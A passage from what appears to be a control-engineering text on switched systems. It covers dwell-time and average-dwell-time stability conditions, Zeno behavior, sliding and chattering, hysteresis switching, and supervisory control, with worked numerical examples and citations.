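With two modes, the module can allow every takeover and still guarantee stability by restricting only the returns. Let mode 1 be the task policy and mode 2 the backup controller, with the same V₁ and V₂ as in the cone rule. V₁ falls while the task policy acts, and V₂ is never more than 10 times V₁, so V₂ at a takeover is at most 10 times the value of V₁ at the last return. If the module allows a return only when V₁ is a fixed percentage lower than at the previous return, V₂ at the takeovers also shrinks toward zero. The module will always allow a return eventually, because V₂ keeps falling toward zero under the backup controller and V₁ is never more than 10 times V₂.

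On the destabilizing trajectory, the task policy starts at (1, 0), and the module stores V₁ = 10. It lets the backup controller take over at (0, −3.01). When the request to switch back comes at (−9.05, 0), V₁ is 820, so the module rejects it. The backup controller stays in control for about another 0.048 seconds, until the state has almost reached the vertical axis and V₁ is below 10 again.

This argument requires a Lyapunov function for the task policy. Learned policies usually come without one, and if V₁ can rise while the policy acts, restricting the returns does not prove stability.

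### Backup controllers with different sampling periods

In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (February 2026), Adhikary and Dey design a system that switches among several backup controllers. If the system leaves its preferred region, the controllers should bring it back by a deadline without letting it leave a larger safe region on the way. The controllers have different sampling periods to save processor time, since a slower controller uses the processor less often.

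The deadline determines how fast each controller's Vᵢ must decay. Let r be the distance from the target state to the nearest edge of the preferred region, and R the distance to the farthest point of the safe region. If the deadline allows n samples, Vᵢ must shrink at every sample by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/n).

Over n samples, Vᵢ then falls to (r/R)² times its initial value, which is enough to bring any state in the controller's sublevel set into the preferred region. Controllers with longer periods must reduce Vᵢ by a larger fraction per sample. If r/R were one half and the deadline 2.5 seconds, a controller with a 20-millisecond period would need to reduce Vᵢ by 1.1 percent per sample, and one with a 300-millisecond period by 16 percent.

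For each period, a convex solver searches for a controller and a matrix Pᵢ that achieve this decay and maximize the sublevel set of Vᵢ inside the safe region. At run time, the decision module considers the controllers whose sublevel sets contain the current state and picks the one with the largest αᵢVᵢ, which gives the largest guaranteed immediate decrease. A controller stays active for at least two samples. If the processor is over budget and the state has been getting safer, the module chooses only among slower controllers.

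Adhikary and Dey simulate the design on linearized models of an aircraft's pitch motion and an inverted pendulum, and obtain these controllers:

| Benchmark | Recovery deadline | Sampling periods of the backup controllers (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 s | 20, 40, 60, 80, 120 |
| Aircraft | 2.5 s | 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 160, 200, 240, 300 |
| Pendulum | 2 s | 20, 40, 60 |
| Pendulum | 2.5 s | 20, 40, 60, 100, 120, 160, 200, 240 |

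For the pendulum with a deadline of 1 second, the sublevel sets were too small to be useful. In one aircraft run, the module starts with the 240-millisecond controller, switches to the 300-millisecond one when the processor budget tightens, and then to the 60-millisecond one when it loosens. The aircraft returns to its preferred region within 2.5 seconds. In the pendulum run, the module must start with a slow controller because the state is outside the sublevel set of a faster one. All the plotted trajectories recover in time.

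The safety guarantee holds under switching because the module always picks a controller whose invariant sublevel set contains the state. The deadline guarantee is weaker because a rule that picks the largest αᵢVᵢ can make the active value jump up, and the published proof does not bound the total increase from these jumps.

If we sample the running pair every eighth of a turn, about 0.025 seconds, and keep each mode for two samples, the rule produces the destabilizing pattern. V₁ and V₂ decay equally fast in their own modes, so the rule picks whichever is larger: V₁ at (1, 0), V₂ at (0, −3.01) and V₁ again at (−9.05, 0). The sublevel sets eventually stop the growth, but the state never settles. Adhikary and Dey's controllers did not behave this way in the simulations, and a bound on the jumps between their Lyapunov functions could rule out this behavior.

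## Dwell time and average dwell time

If each switch raises the value of the active mode's Lyapunov function by at most a known factor, a long enough wait before the next switch undoes the rise. A *dwell time* is a minimum time between consecutive switches. It restricts only the timing of switches, so the stability guarantee holds for any state at the switch and any order of modes.

### How long to wait

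Suppose that each mode i has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, and that there are numbers λ > 0 and μ ≥ 1 such that

- Vᵢ' ≤ −λVᵢ while mode i is active, and
- Vⱼ(x) ≤ μVᵢ(x) for every state x and every pair of modes i and j.

Let W be the active value. Between switches, W falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). At a switch from mode i to mode j the state does not move, but W changes from Vᵢ(x) to Vⱼ(x), which is at most μ times as large. So if a time τ passes between two switches, W just after the second is at most μe^(−λτ) times W just after the first. This factor is below 1 exactly when

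τ > ln μ / λ.

If all switches are at least τ_d apart, at most 1 + t/τ_d of them fit into a time t, and therefore

W(t) ≤ μ^(1 + t/τ_d) e^(−λt) W(0) = μ e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ_d)t) W(0).

The constants are the same for every switching signal with this dwell time, so a dwell time above (ln μ)/λ gives uniform exponential stability over all such signals.

For quadratic functions Vᵢ = xᵀPᵢx, the smallest possible μ is the largest eigenvalue of PⱼPᵢ⁻¹ over all pairs of modes. If a single P works for every mode, the modes share a common Lyapunov function, so μ = 1 and the required dwell time is zero. Suitable λ and μ exist for any finite set of stable linear modes, so some dwell time always works. Morse (1996), in *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching*, used dwell-time switching in a supervisor that tries controllers from a given family to bring the output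 of an imprecisely known plant to a constant target. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, credit a lemma in that 1996 paper with the result that a large enough dwell time guarantees exponential stability.

For the pair in the running example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² give λ = 2 and μ = 10. The bound is (ln 10)/2 ≈ 1.151 seconds, about 23 times the duration of a quarter turn.

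That is nearly the shortest dwell time that works. If the state starts at (1, 0) in mode 1 and the system switches every 23 quarter turns, or 1.142 seconds, the state makes 5.75 revolutions between switches and moves from the narrow end of an ellipse to the long end. In each mode, its distance from the origin grows by a factor of √10 × e^(−1.142) ≈ 1.009, so the state slowly diverges. With 25 quarter turns, or 1.242 seconds, the factor is 0.913 and the state converges. The shortest safe dwell time lies between 1.142 and 1.151 seconds.

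The pair in the running example also converges at some much shorter switching intervals. But a dwell time permits every longer interval, so a safe dwell time must exceed every interval that can cause instability. For this pair, the longest of those are close to 23 quarter turns.

### Allowing occasional quick switches

A fixed dwell time keeps a controller active for a set period even if it performs badly. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, warn that performance may become unacceptable before the next switch is allowed, and that a nonlinear plant may even escape to infinity in finite time. For example, a state that obeys x' = x² − x returns to zero if it starts between 0 and 1. If it starts at 2, it becomes infinite after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 seconds, before a dwell time of 1.151 seconds would allow a switch.

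Hespanha and Morse proposed a weaker restriction in 1999, partly to analyze supervisors that use hysteresis to limit how often they switch. Let N be the number of switches in an interval of length T. A switching signal has *average dwell time* τₐ if

N ≤ N₀ + T/τₐ

for every interval, where N₀ is a constant called the *chatter bound*. With N₀ = 1 this is an ordinary dwell time, since two switches less than τₐ apart would fit into an interval that allows fewer than two. With N₀ = 5, five switches can follow each other almost immediately, as long as the system switches rarely enough afterwards.

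The stability condition follows from the same argument. Over an interval of length T, the active value decays for the whole time and jumps N times, so

W(end) ≤ μ^N e^(−λT) W(start) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^(−(λ − ln μ/τₐ)T) W(start).

The exponent is negative when τₐ > ln μ/λ, which is the same threshold as before and does not depend on N₀. To make the distance from the origin decay at rate κ, we need τₐ ≥ ln μ/(λ − 2κ). In the running pair, each mode alone decays at rate 1, and an average dwell time of 2.30 seconds guarantees decay at half that rate.

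The chatter bound determines how much temporary growth is possible. For the running pair, the inequality gives

|x(t)| ≤ (√10)^(N₀+1) e^(−(1 − 1.151/τₐ)t) |x(0)|,

so each additional quick switch multiplies the permitted growth by 3.16. For N₀ = 5, the factor in front is 1,000. Most of this growth can really happen. If the system starts at (1, 0) in mode 1 and makes five switches a quarter turn apart, its distance from the origin is 742 after six quarter turns, or 0.30 seconds. With τₐ = 2 seconds, the bound guarantees a return to within the starting distance only after about 16 seconds. A robot would probably hit something long before then, so a designer needs to limit N₀ as well as τₐ.

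It also matters that the limit applies to every interval. Lin and Antsaklis state it only for intervals that begin at time zero, which is enough to prove convergence without disturbances but allows a burst of switches after a long period without any. With τₐ = 2, the pair in the running example could go 100 seconds without switching and then make 50 switches a quarter turn apart. A small disturbance just before this burst would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴.

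Hespanha and Morse extend the result to nonlinear modes, but a finite μ may not exist for the modes' Lyapunov functions. For example, if V₁ = x² and V₂ = x⁴, then V₁/V₂ grows without bound as x approaches 0, and V₂/V₁ does so as |x| increases. The designer then has to find other functions or restrict the analysis to a region where a finite μ exists.

### Minimum dwell time from matrix inequalities

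The bound ln μ/λ assumes that each switch happens at the worst possible state and that each mode decays at the slowest rate. A method due to Geromel and Colaneri avoids both assumptions by looking at where the state can be after the minimum time. As Colaneri, in *Analysis and Control of Linear Switched Systems*, explains, a dwell time T is safe if there are positive definite matrices Pᵢ such that

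AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ is negative definite for every i, and

e^(AᵢᵀT) Pⱼ e^(AᵢT) − Pᵢ is negative definite for every i ≠ j.

The second condition requires the new mode's function to be smaller after mode i has run for a time T than Vᵢ was when mode i switched on. If mode i runs for longer than T, we can split its run into an extra stretch followed by a stretch of exactly T. Vᵢ falls during the extra stretch by the first condition, and the second condition covers the rest. The values of the active mode's function just after each switch therefore form a decreasing sequence.

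For a fixed T, these are linear matrix inequalities in the unknown Pᵢ, so a solver can check them. The designer then searches for the smallest T that works. The resulting dwell time is never longer than the simpler bound, because the functions used for that bound satisfy both conditions for every T > ln μ/λ.

Colaneri's example has the matrices

[0 1; −10 −1] and [0 1; −0.1 −0.5],

which describe a mass on a stiff spring and on a soft one, with different friction. An older method bounds each mode by ‖e^(At)‖ ≤ e^(a − bt) and uses a/b as the dwell time, minimized over the possible a and b. The results compare as follows.

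| Method | Sufficient dwell time (s) |
|---|---|
| Bound on the norm of e^(At) | 6.66 |
| Matrix inequalities | 2.76 |
| Exact minimum | 2.708 |

Similar inequalities can bound the integral of |x|² over all future time. For the initial state (1, 1), Colaneri obtains a bound of 100.6 if the system switches every 3 seconds. If the system may also wait longer between switches, the bound increases to 147.9 because it must cover many more switching signals.

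A sharp bound on the dwell time may not ensure stability when applied to the average dwell time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample, as well as necessary and sufficient conditions for stability under an average dwell time, in terms of multiple Lyapunov functions.

The running pair shows the same effect. It is stable with a fixed dwell time of 1.150 seconds. That dwell time rules out runs of exactly 23 quarter turns, and in a slightly longer run the state passes the axis before the switch, so the active value jumps by less than a factor of 10. But an average dwell time of 1.150 seconds allows some shorter runs. If the system repeats eleven runs of 23 quarter turns followed by one of 25, the average is 1.1508 seconds, and a chatter bound of 1.1 is enough to permit the pattern. All the switches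 happen on the axes, and the distance from the origin grows by 0.6 percent every twelve switches. Other mixtures of 23 and 25 quarter turns diverge for any average below (ln 10)/2, so the simple bound is exact here for average dwell time.

### A separate dwell time for each mode

A single λ for all modes has to be the slowest of their decay rates, so the fast modes run longer than necessary. If Vᵢ decays at its own rate λᵢ, mode i needs to run only for ln μ/λᵢ. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues propose a *mode-dependent average dwell time* in *Stabilization of Switched Linear Systems with Stable Subsystems*.

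If we replace the −1 entries in mode 2 of the running pair with −4, V₂ decays at rate 8 and mode 2 needs a dwell time of only 0.288 seconds. Mode 1 still needs 1.151 seconds.

With two modes, a long run in one can also make up for a short run in the other. One cycle consists of a time t₁ in mode 1, a time t₂ in mode 2 and two switches, so the active value changes by at most the factor μ²e^(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂). If every cycle has the same running times, the system converges when

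λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ > 2 ln μ.

In the modified pair, mode 1 can run for only half a second at a time if mode 2 then runs for at least 0.45 seconds. This calculation does not require both rates to be positive, so it is useful for a task policy that has no proof of stability.

### A mode with no stability proof

Let V₁ belong to the task policy and V₂ to the backup controller. Suppose that V₁ grows at a rate of at most g under the policy, so V₁' ≤ gV₁, and that V₂' ≤ −λV₂ under the backup. If the policy acts for a time t₁ and the backup for a time t₂, the active value changes over the cycle by at most the factor

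μ² e^(gt₁ − λt₂).

This is below 1 when

t₂ > (gt₁ + 2 ln μ)/λ.

For g = 0.5, λ = 2 and μ = 10, ten seconds of the policy require (5 + 4.61)/2 ≈ 4.8 seconds of the backup. The result depends strongly on the length of the cycle:

| Time under the policy (s) | Backup time needed (s) | Backup's share of the cycle | Possible growth in √V₁ under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 72% | 1.3 times |
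| 10 | 4.8 | 32% | 12 times |
| 100 | 27.3 | 21% | 72 billion times |

In short cycles, the backup spends most of its time undoing the jumps from the two switches, but in long cycles these jumps hardly matter, and the backup's share of the time approaches g/(g + λ), here 20 percent. However, a long run under the policy may carry the state very far away before the backup takes over. The convergence condition alone does not prevent this, so the designer also needs to limit how long each run under the policy can last.

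When the running times vary, the designer can limit the total times instead. Suppose that over an interval the policy acts for a total time T_p and the backup for a total time T_b, with N switches. Then

W(end) ≤ μ^N e^(gT_p − λT_b) W(start).

Choose a number β between 0 and λ and require

T_b/T_p ≥ (g + β)/(λ − β).

Rearranging this gives gT_p − λT_b ≤ −β(T_p + T_b). Apart from the jumps, the active value then shrinks as if the system were always in a mode with decay rate β, and an average dwell time above ln μ/β ensures convergence. *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems* (Zhai et al., 2001) combines two such conditions, a minimum average dwell time and a limit on the ratio of the activation times.

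With the numbers above, β = 1 requires the backup to act at least 60 percent of the time and the average dwell time to exceed 2.3 seconds. With β = 0.25, the backup's share can be as low as 30 percent, but the average dwell time must exceed 9.2 seconds. The limit on the policy's time, like the limit on the number of switches, is safest when it applies to every interval, with a fixed allowance. Otherwise a long period under the backup would permit a correspondingly excessive run under the policy.

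These calculations are valid only if g is a proven bound. For a linear mode with V = |x|², g can be the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ. For a neural network, the designer must prove V₁' ≤ gV₁ at every state the system may visit. Simulations cannot establish this because they may miss the state with the fastest growth. In the earlier example x' = x² − x, V = x² changes at the rate 2(x − 1)V, so no single g works for all x. If some other argument shows that x never exceeds 3, then g = 4 works. If a policy pushes the plant away from its rest position, V₁ grows from zero and no finite g is large enough. The designer can still try to prove V₁' ≤ gV₁ + c for a constant c, but this shows only that the state ends up near the rest position.

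Using the backup's function V₂ for both controllers avoids the factor μ, because switches then cause no jumps, but V₂ may grow very fast under the policy. If mode 1 of the running pair were the policy and mode 2 the backup, V₂ could grow in mode 1 at a rate of up to 311 per second. At that rate, offsetting ten milliseconds of the policy would take nearly 1.6 seconds of the backup, even though mode 1 is stable by itself.

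A mode may also be unstable because the system has lost a measurement. *Gaussian Process-Based Scalar Field Estimation in GPS-Denied Environments* (2025) sets a minimum dwell time for regions where GPS is available and a maximum for regions where it is not, so that a Lyapunov function of the error stays between two chosen limits. In the simplest case, this function grows at rate g without GPS and decays at rate λ with it. If the upper limit is 100 times the lower one, g = 0.5 and λ = 2, a system that starts at the lower limit can spend at most 9.2 seconds without GPS. The function then takes 2.3 seconds with GPS to return from the upper limit to the lower one.

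### Estimating dwell times from data

These formulas all need decay rates and Lyapunov functions, which designers usually compute from a model. *Data-based computation of stabilizing minimum dwell times for discrete-time switched linear systems* (Kundu, 2020) computes them from recorded trajectories instead. In discrete time, if each Vᵢ falls to at most a fraction r of its value in every step, a dwell time of more than ln μ/|ln r| steps is sufficient for stability.

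The method applies to stable linear modes whose state is a list of recent values of one quantity. With n state variables, every state is a combination of any n linearly independent states, so n recorded steps from such states determine what the mode does to all others. A solver can therefore look for Pᵢ and r using only the recordings. In an example with five modes and five state variables, Kundu finds r = 0.7 and μ ≈ 9.41. The bound is 6.3 steps, so the dwell time is 7. The method assumes that the recordings contain no noise.

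Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, allow random disturbances and update the dwell times while the system runs. After each switch, their algorithm learns which mode comes next and decides how long to remain in the current one. It aims to reduce the expected squared distance from the origin to a fraction α of its value between consecutive switches, apart from a constant due to the disturbances. When the model is known, a sufficient number of steps is

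(ln qᵢ + ln qⱼ + ln(1/α)) / |ln(1 − h)|.

Here qᵢ and qⱼ are the ratios of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P for the current and next modes, and h is the fraction by which the current mode's Lyapunov function is guaranteed to fall in one step without disturbances. For qᵢ = qⱼ = 4, h = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the system must stay in the current mode for 16 steps.

When the model is unknown, the algorithm uses the data to estimate each mode's matrices and a region that contains the true matrices with high probability. It subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty when it computes h, which makes h smaller and the dwell time longer. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues bound how far the estimated dwell time can exceed the one for a known model, and this bound tightens as the estimates improve. Until a mode has enough data to certify a learned controller, the algorithm uses a known stabilizing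 controller and computes the dwell time from that controller's Lyapunov function.

The guarantee holds only if every mode has such a fallback controller and the initial estimate is close enough to the true matrices. Both data-based methods also assume linear modes, so neither gives the growth bound g for a neural network that controls a nonlinear plant.

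## Zeno behavior, chattering and hysteresis

A dwell time rules out infinitely fast switching by definition. Without one, a switching rule that depends on the state can produce infinitely many switches in a finite time. Engineers call this *Zeno behavior*, after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea. The stability proofs in the previous sections assume finitely many switches in any bounded time, so they do not cover systems with this behavior.

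### Two tanks and one hose

Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (2000), in *Hybrid Automata*, illustrate Zeno behavior with an example from Alur and Henzinger. Two tanks each lose water at a rate of 2, and a hose that can fill only one tank at a time adds water at a rate of 3. To keep each tank above its limit, the controller moves the hose to a tank as soon as the level there falls to the limit. In the model, moving the hose takes no time.

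A tank's excess is the amount of water it holds above the limit. If both tanks start with an excess of 1 and the hose starts in tank 1, the first switches are as follows.

| Time | Excess in tank 1 | Excess in tank 2 | Hose moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Tank 2 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 | Tank 1 |
| 1.625 | 0.375 | 0 | Tank 2 |
| 1.8125 | 0 | 0.1875 | Tank 1 |

From the second switch on, each wait is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many switches occur before t = 2. We can also find this time from the total excess, which starts at 2 and runs out at t = 2 because the tanks together lose 4 and gain 3 per unit time. In general, if the inflow exceeds each outflow but not their sum, the switches accumulate at a time equal to the initial total excess divided by the total outflow minus the inflow.

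Suppose a designer wants to prove that neither level ever falls below its limit. Both levels start above their limits. Between switches, one level rises and the other falls, and the hose moves when the falling level reaches its limit. By induction, neither level is below its limit after any number of switches. The proof is valid, but it covers only times before t = 2, because the model's solution does not extend past that time. Real tanks keep draining after t = 2, and at least one of them must then be below its limit. A stability proof that proceeds by induction on the switches has the same gap.

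Zheng, Lee and Ames (2006), in *Beyond Zeno*, conclude that a model with Zeno behavior is incomplete. A simulation of such a model effectively halts just before the switches accumulate, because each switch takes some computing time. To complete the tank model, they add a third mode in which each tank gets half of the inflow. With the numbers above, both levels then fall at a rate of 0.5.

*On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* (Johansson, 1999) shows that other completions can lead to different behavior. Suppose the outflows are 2 and 3 and the inflow is 4. If the hose divides its time equally, tank 1 stays at its limit and tank 2 falls at rate 1. If the hose always goes to the tank that is further below its limit, both fall at 0.5. The original model cannot determine which will happen, because it leaves out the relevant details of the hose.

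Zeno behavior can be harmless. Johansson's lecture *Zeno Hybrid Automata* includes the example of a ball that loses half its speed at every bounce. If it leaves the ground at 10 m/s and gravity is 10 m/s², it bounces infinitely many times in 4 seconds and then lies still. In the tanks, however, the accumulating switches hide a failure. *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems*, by Heymann, Lin and colleagues, describes this as a typical cause of Zeno behavior, in which a controller meant to keep the state within a set cannot do so and switches faster and faster. *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata* (Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, 1999) shows that a model of a mobile robot that switches between behaviors can also be Zeno, and repairs the model by adding modes.

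The running pair cannot be Zeno under the quadrant rules, because each quarter turn takes 0.0497 seconds at any distance from the origin.

### Sliding along a switching surface

In the tank model some time passes between any two switches, although less and less. A different problem occurs when both modes push the state toward the surface where they switch. Jungers (2015), in *(Discrete-time) Switched systems*, gives the simplest case:

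x' = −1 for x > 0,  x' = +1 for x < 0.

A state that starts at x = 2 reaches zero after 2 seconds. It cannot become negative because the other mode would push it back, so it stays at zero. Engineers call this *sliding*. In systems with more state variables, the state can move along the switching surface as it slides. No ordinary switching signal describes sliding, because the state spends no time in either mode between switches.

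Filippov's solution is to let the state move with a weighted average of the two velocities. Let f₁ and f₂ be the velocities of the modes at a point on the surface, and let n be a vector perpendicular to the surface. The average velocity is

(1 − α)f₁ + αf₂, with α = n·f₁ / (n·f₁ − n·f₂).

With this α, the average velocity has no component perpendicular to the surface, so the state stays on the surface. In the example above, α is 1/2 and the average velocity is zero. Where several surfaces meet, *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) allows any weighted average of the neighboring velocities. If both modes point away from the surface, a state on it could leave on either side at any moment. *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) points out that Filippov's method does not resolve this case.

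The averaged motion can be unstable even if both modes are stable. Take the pair whose equal average was unstable earlier,

B₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1],  B₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1].

Suppose the controller uses the mode that feeds the smaller component, which is B₁ where x₁ < x₂ and B₂ where x₁ > x₂. A state starting at (1, 0) follows B₂ for a quarter of a second, until its components are equal. At a point (s, s) with s > 0, the velocity is (3s, −s) in mode B₁ and (−s, 3s) in mode B₂, so each mode drives the state toward the line x₁ = x₂ from its own side. The average velocity is (s, s), so the state slides outward along the line and grows as e^t. Five seconds after the start, each component is about 90.

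This system also appears to pass a test based on multiple Lyapunov functions. Let

V₁ = x₁² + 5x₂²,  V₂ = 5x₁² + x₂².

V₁ decreases everywhere in mode B₁, and V₂ decreases everywhere in mode B₂. The two are equal on the switching line, so the active value does not jump there. Yet during sliding this value grows as e^(2t), because the state moves in a direction that neither mode would take by itself. With a real controller, the growth comes from small upward jumps at the switches. The controller detects each crossing slightly late, when the state is already past the line and the new mode's function is a little larger than the old one's. Together, these jumps outweigh the decay between them.

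Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*, warn that stability analysis needs particular care when sliding or Zeno behavior can occur. A designer who uses multiple Lyapunov functions should therefore find the parts of the switching surface where both modes point inward and check the averaged motion there. A smooth common Lyapunov function makes this check unnecessary, because a function that decreases along both velocities also decreases along every weighted average of them. The running pair cannot slide if the switching surfaces are lines through the origin, because both modes rotate the state clockwise and carry it across every such line.

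### Chattering in digital controllers

A digital controller can switch at most once per sample, so it cannot show Zeno behavior. Jungers gives this as one reason to study switched systems in discrete time. But where the ideal system would slide or switch infinitely often, the digital one may switch at every sample, which is called *chattering*.

If a controller samples Jungers's example every 10 milliseconds, the state eventually jumps back and forth across zero, staying within 0.01 of it. The actuator reverses 100 times a second, or 360,000 times an hour. A relay designed for a million operations would reach that number in less than three hours. Gears and valves also wear faster, because each reversal closes the gap between their parts and knocks them together.

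Chattering wastes power too. The actuator in this example always pushes with full strength, although the average push is zero. The heat in a motor winding grows with the square of the current, so the motor gets as hot as it would under a constant full load. Rapid reversals can also shake flexible parts of the machine. If the actuator is too slow to follow the commands, the plant receives an input that neither controller commanded, so the proofs for the two controllers no longer apply.

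Faster sampling keeps the state closer to the surface but increases the number of reversals in proportion to the sampling rate. It also does not remove an instability. With B₁ and B₂ and a sampling period of 10 milliseconds, the chattering state grows at almost exactly the same rate as the sliding state.

### Separate thresholds for takeover and return

Chattering is likely in a Simplex design if the takeover and return conditions use the same threshold. The task policy may push the state outward across the threshold and the backup controller may push it back. A system with one state variable shows this. Let

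x' = x under the policy,  x' = −x under the backup.

If the backup takes over at |x| = 1 and control returns to the policy as soon as |x| drops below 1, the ideal system slides. The average velocity at x = 1 is zero, so the state stays at the edge of the permitted region forever.

*Hysteresis* separates the thresholds. The backup still takes over at |x| = 1, but the policy returns only when |x| has fallen to h, a number between 0 and 1. Under the policy, |x| grows as e^t and takes a time ln(1/h) to rise from h to 1. The backup needs the same time to bring it down again. One cycle therefore lasts

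2 ln(1/h),

which shrinks to zero as h approaches 1.

| Return threshold h | Length of a cycle (s) | Switches per second | Average of \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 99 | 0.995 |

Each controller acts half the time, whatever the value of h. A lower return threshold makes switches less frequent and keeps the state further from the limit on average. It also rules out Zeno behavior. Johansson's lecture shows that if a system switches only at the edges of its modes' regions, and the state does not jump, switches can accumulate only where these edges meet. Here the edges are |x| = 1 and |x| = h, which do not meet. In the tank example, the edges meet where both tanks are at their limits.

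The gap between the thresholds must be wide enough to allow for the hardware's sampling period and measurement error. With a sampling period of 10 milliseconds and h above about 0.99, the state crosses the whole gap within one sample, and the controller may chatter as before. If the measured |x| can be wrong by ±0.05, the backup may take over when the true value is only 0.95, and the next measurement may be as low as 0.90. The return threshold should then be below 0.90, or the policy could regain control immediately.

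Hysteresis limits how often the system switches but does not necessarily make it stable. In the example above, the state moves between h and 1 forever and never settles at zero. Hysteresis may not even prevent divergence. For the pair B₁ and B₂, replace the single switching line by two. The controller keeps feeding a component until it is R times as large as the other, and then changes mode. The ratio of the fed component to the other increases by 4 per second, so each mode runs for a time

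T = (R − 1/R)/4,

and over each run the larger component is multiplied by Re^(−T).

For R = 2, each run lasts 0.375 seconds and the state diverges, growing by a factor of 1.37 per run. For R = 5, it still diverges, by a factor of 1.5 per run. The factor falls below 1 only when R exceeds about 8.8. At that point each run lasts about 2.18 seconds, the limit found earlier for equal alternation between these modes. Widening the gap only until the chattering stops would therefore leave a system that still diverges.

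### Hysteresis in supervisory control

Hysteresis can also limit switching among many controllers. Suppose a robot arm carries a load of unknown weight. The designer prepares a model for each of several possible weights and a controller for each model. A *supervisor* compares the models' predictions with the measured motion and uses the controller whose model fits best.

Hespanha and colleagues describe how such a supervisor works. For each model p, it computes the prediction error e_p and a running score

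J_p(t) = ε + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2r(t−s)) e_p(s)² ds.

A low score means a good fit. The forgetting rate r determines how quickly old errors stop affecting the score, and the small positive constant ε keeps every score above zero.

If the supervisor always chose the lowest score, two similar models could trade places constantly. Early versions of hysteresis switching, by Middleton and coworkers in 1988 and by Morse, Mayne and Goodwin in 1992, therefore switched only when the active model's score exceeded the lowest by a fixed amount. Hespanha's *scale-independent* version, from 1998, uses a ratio instead. The supervisor keeps the active controller until

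(1 + δ) × (lowest score) ≤ (score of the active model),

and then switches to the controller with the lowest score. With δ = 0.5, for example, the active model's score must be at least 50 percent higher than the best. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes nothing, so the designer does not have to guess how large the errors will be.

Scale independence also makes it possible to count the switches. Multiply every score by e^(2rt). The supervisor's decisions stay the same, but now no score ever falls, since

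e^(2rt) J_p(t) = εe^(2rt) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(2rs) e_p(s)² ds.

Suppose the supervisor selects model q when its scaled score is 10, the lowest of all. The lowest score never falls, so it stays at least 10. The supervisor drops q only when q's score reaches 1 + δ times the lowest score, which is at least 10(1 + δ). If the supervisor later selects q again, q's score is still at least that high. Each time a model is selected again, its score has therefore grown by a factor of at least 1 + δ since its previous selection.

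A selected model always has the lowest score, so its score cannot exceed that of the true model. Let G be the ratio of the true model's scaled score at the end of an interval to the lowest scaled score at its start. Each model can then be selected at most 1 + ln G/ln(1 + δ) times, and with m models the number of switches N satisfies

N ≤ m + m ln G / ln(1 + δ).

Hespanha and colleagues give the same bound with an extra 1.

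If there is no noise and one of the models is exactly right, that model's error decays to zero. If ε is also set to zero and all scores start at positive values, G stays below a fixed limit. The supervisor therefore switches only finitely many times and then keeps one controller. That controller's model may not be the true one, but it predicts the output well enough for the controller to bring the output to zero.

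With noise, switching typically never stops. Hespanha and Morse point out that earlier analyses depended on its stopping, which is why they needed the concept of average dwell time. If the noise is bounded, the true model's unscaled score stays below some constant C. Over an interval of length T, ln G is then at most ln(C/ε) + 2rT, and the bound becomes

N ≤ N₀ + T/τₐ, with τₐ = ln(1 + δ)/(2rm) and N₀ = m + m ln(C/ε)/ln(1 + δ).

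This is an average dwell time τₐ with chatter bound N₀. For five models, r = 0.05 per second and δ = 1, τₐ is 1.39 seconds. Raising δ to 3 doubles τₐ to 2.77 seconds, but the supervisor may then keep using a model whose score is up to four times the lowest. Halving r also doubles τₐ, but it lengthens the supervisor's memory, so the supervisor reacts more slowly if the load changes.

The designer can meet the average dwell time that stability requires by making δ large enough and r small enough, without knowing how strong the noise is. All signals then stay bounded. But the noise does affect the chatter bound N₀. If C is 100 times ε in the example above, N₀ is about 38, which can allow very large temporary growth.

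The average dwell time also shrinks as m grows, which is a problem when the unknown weight can take any value in a range. Hespanha and colleagues solve this by dividing the range into a finite number of parts, each small enough for one controller to handle. The supervisor compares the best score in the active part with the best score overall, so m is the number of parts. The design also tolerates small errors in the form of the models, provided the starting state is not too large.

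Mitra and Liberzon, in *Stability of Hybrid Automata with Average Dwell Time*, show how to formally check the average dwell time of switching logic. They add a counter that goes up by 1 at every switch and down by 1 every τₐ seconds. The system has average dwell time τₐ with chatter bound N₀ exactly when the counter never rises more than N₀ above its lowest earlier value. This condition is about reachable states, so software for proving invariants can verify it. They prove the condition by hand for the hysteresis logic.

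### Hysteresis compared with a dwell timer

In the one-dimensional example, a dwell timer can let the state grow very large by keeping an unstable mode active. Suppose the policy is more aggressive, with x' = 10x, and regains control at |x| = 0.5. With hysteresis, the backup takes over 0.07 seconds later, when |x| reaches 1. With a timer that holds every mode for at least one second, |x| would grow to about 11,000 before the backup could take over.

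The timer guarantees a minimum time between switches even if the designer has misjudged how fast the plant moves. Hysteresis gives no such guarantee, because a faster plant crosses the gap between the thresholds sooner. The supervisor's logic also has no fixed minimum and limits switching only on average.

Hespanha and colleagues note that supervisors with dwell timers can also work for linear plants with unknown parameters, but do not settle which of the two performs better in practice.

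## Stability compared with keeping within constraints

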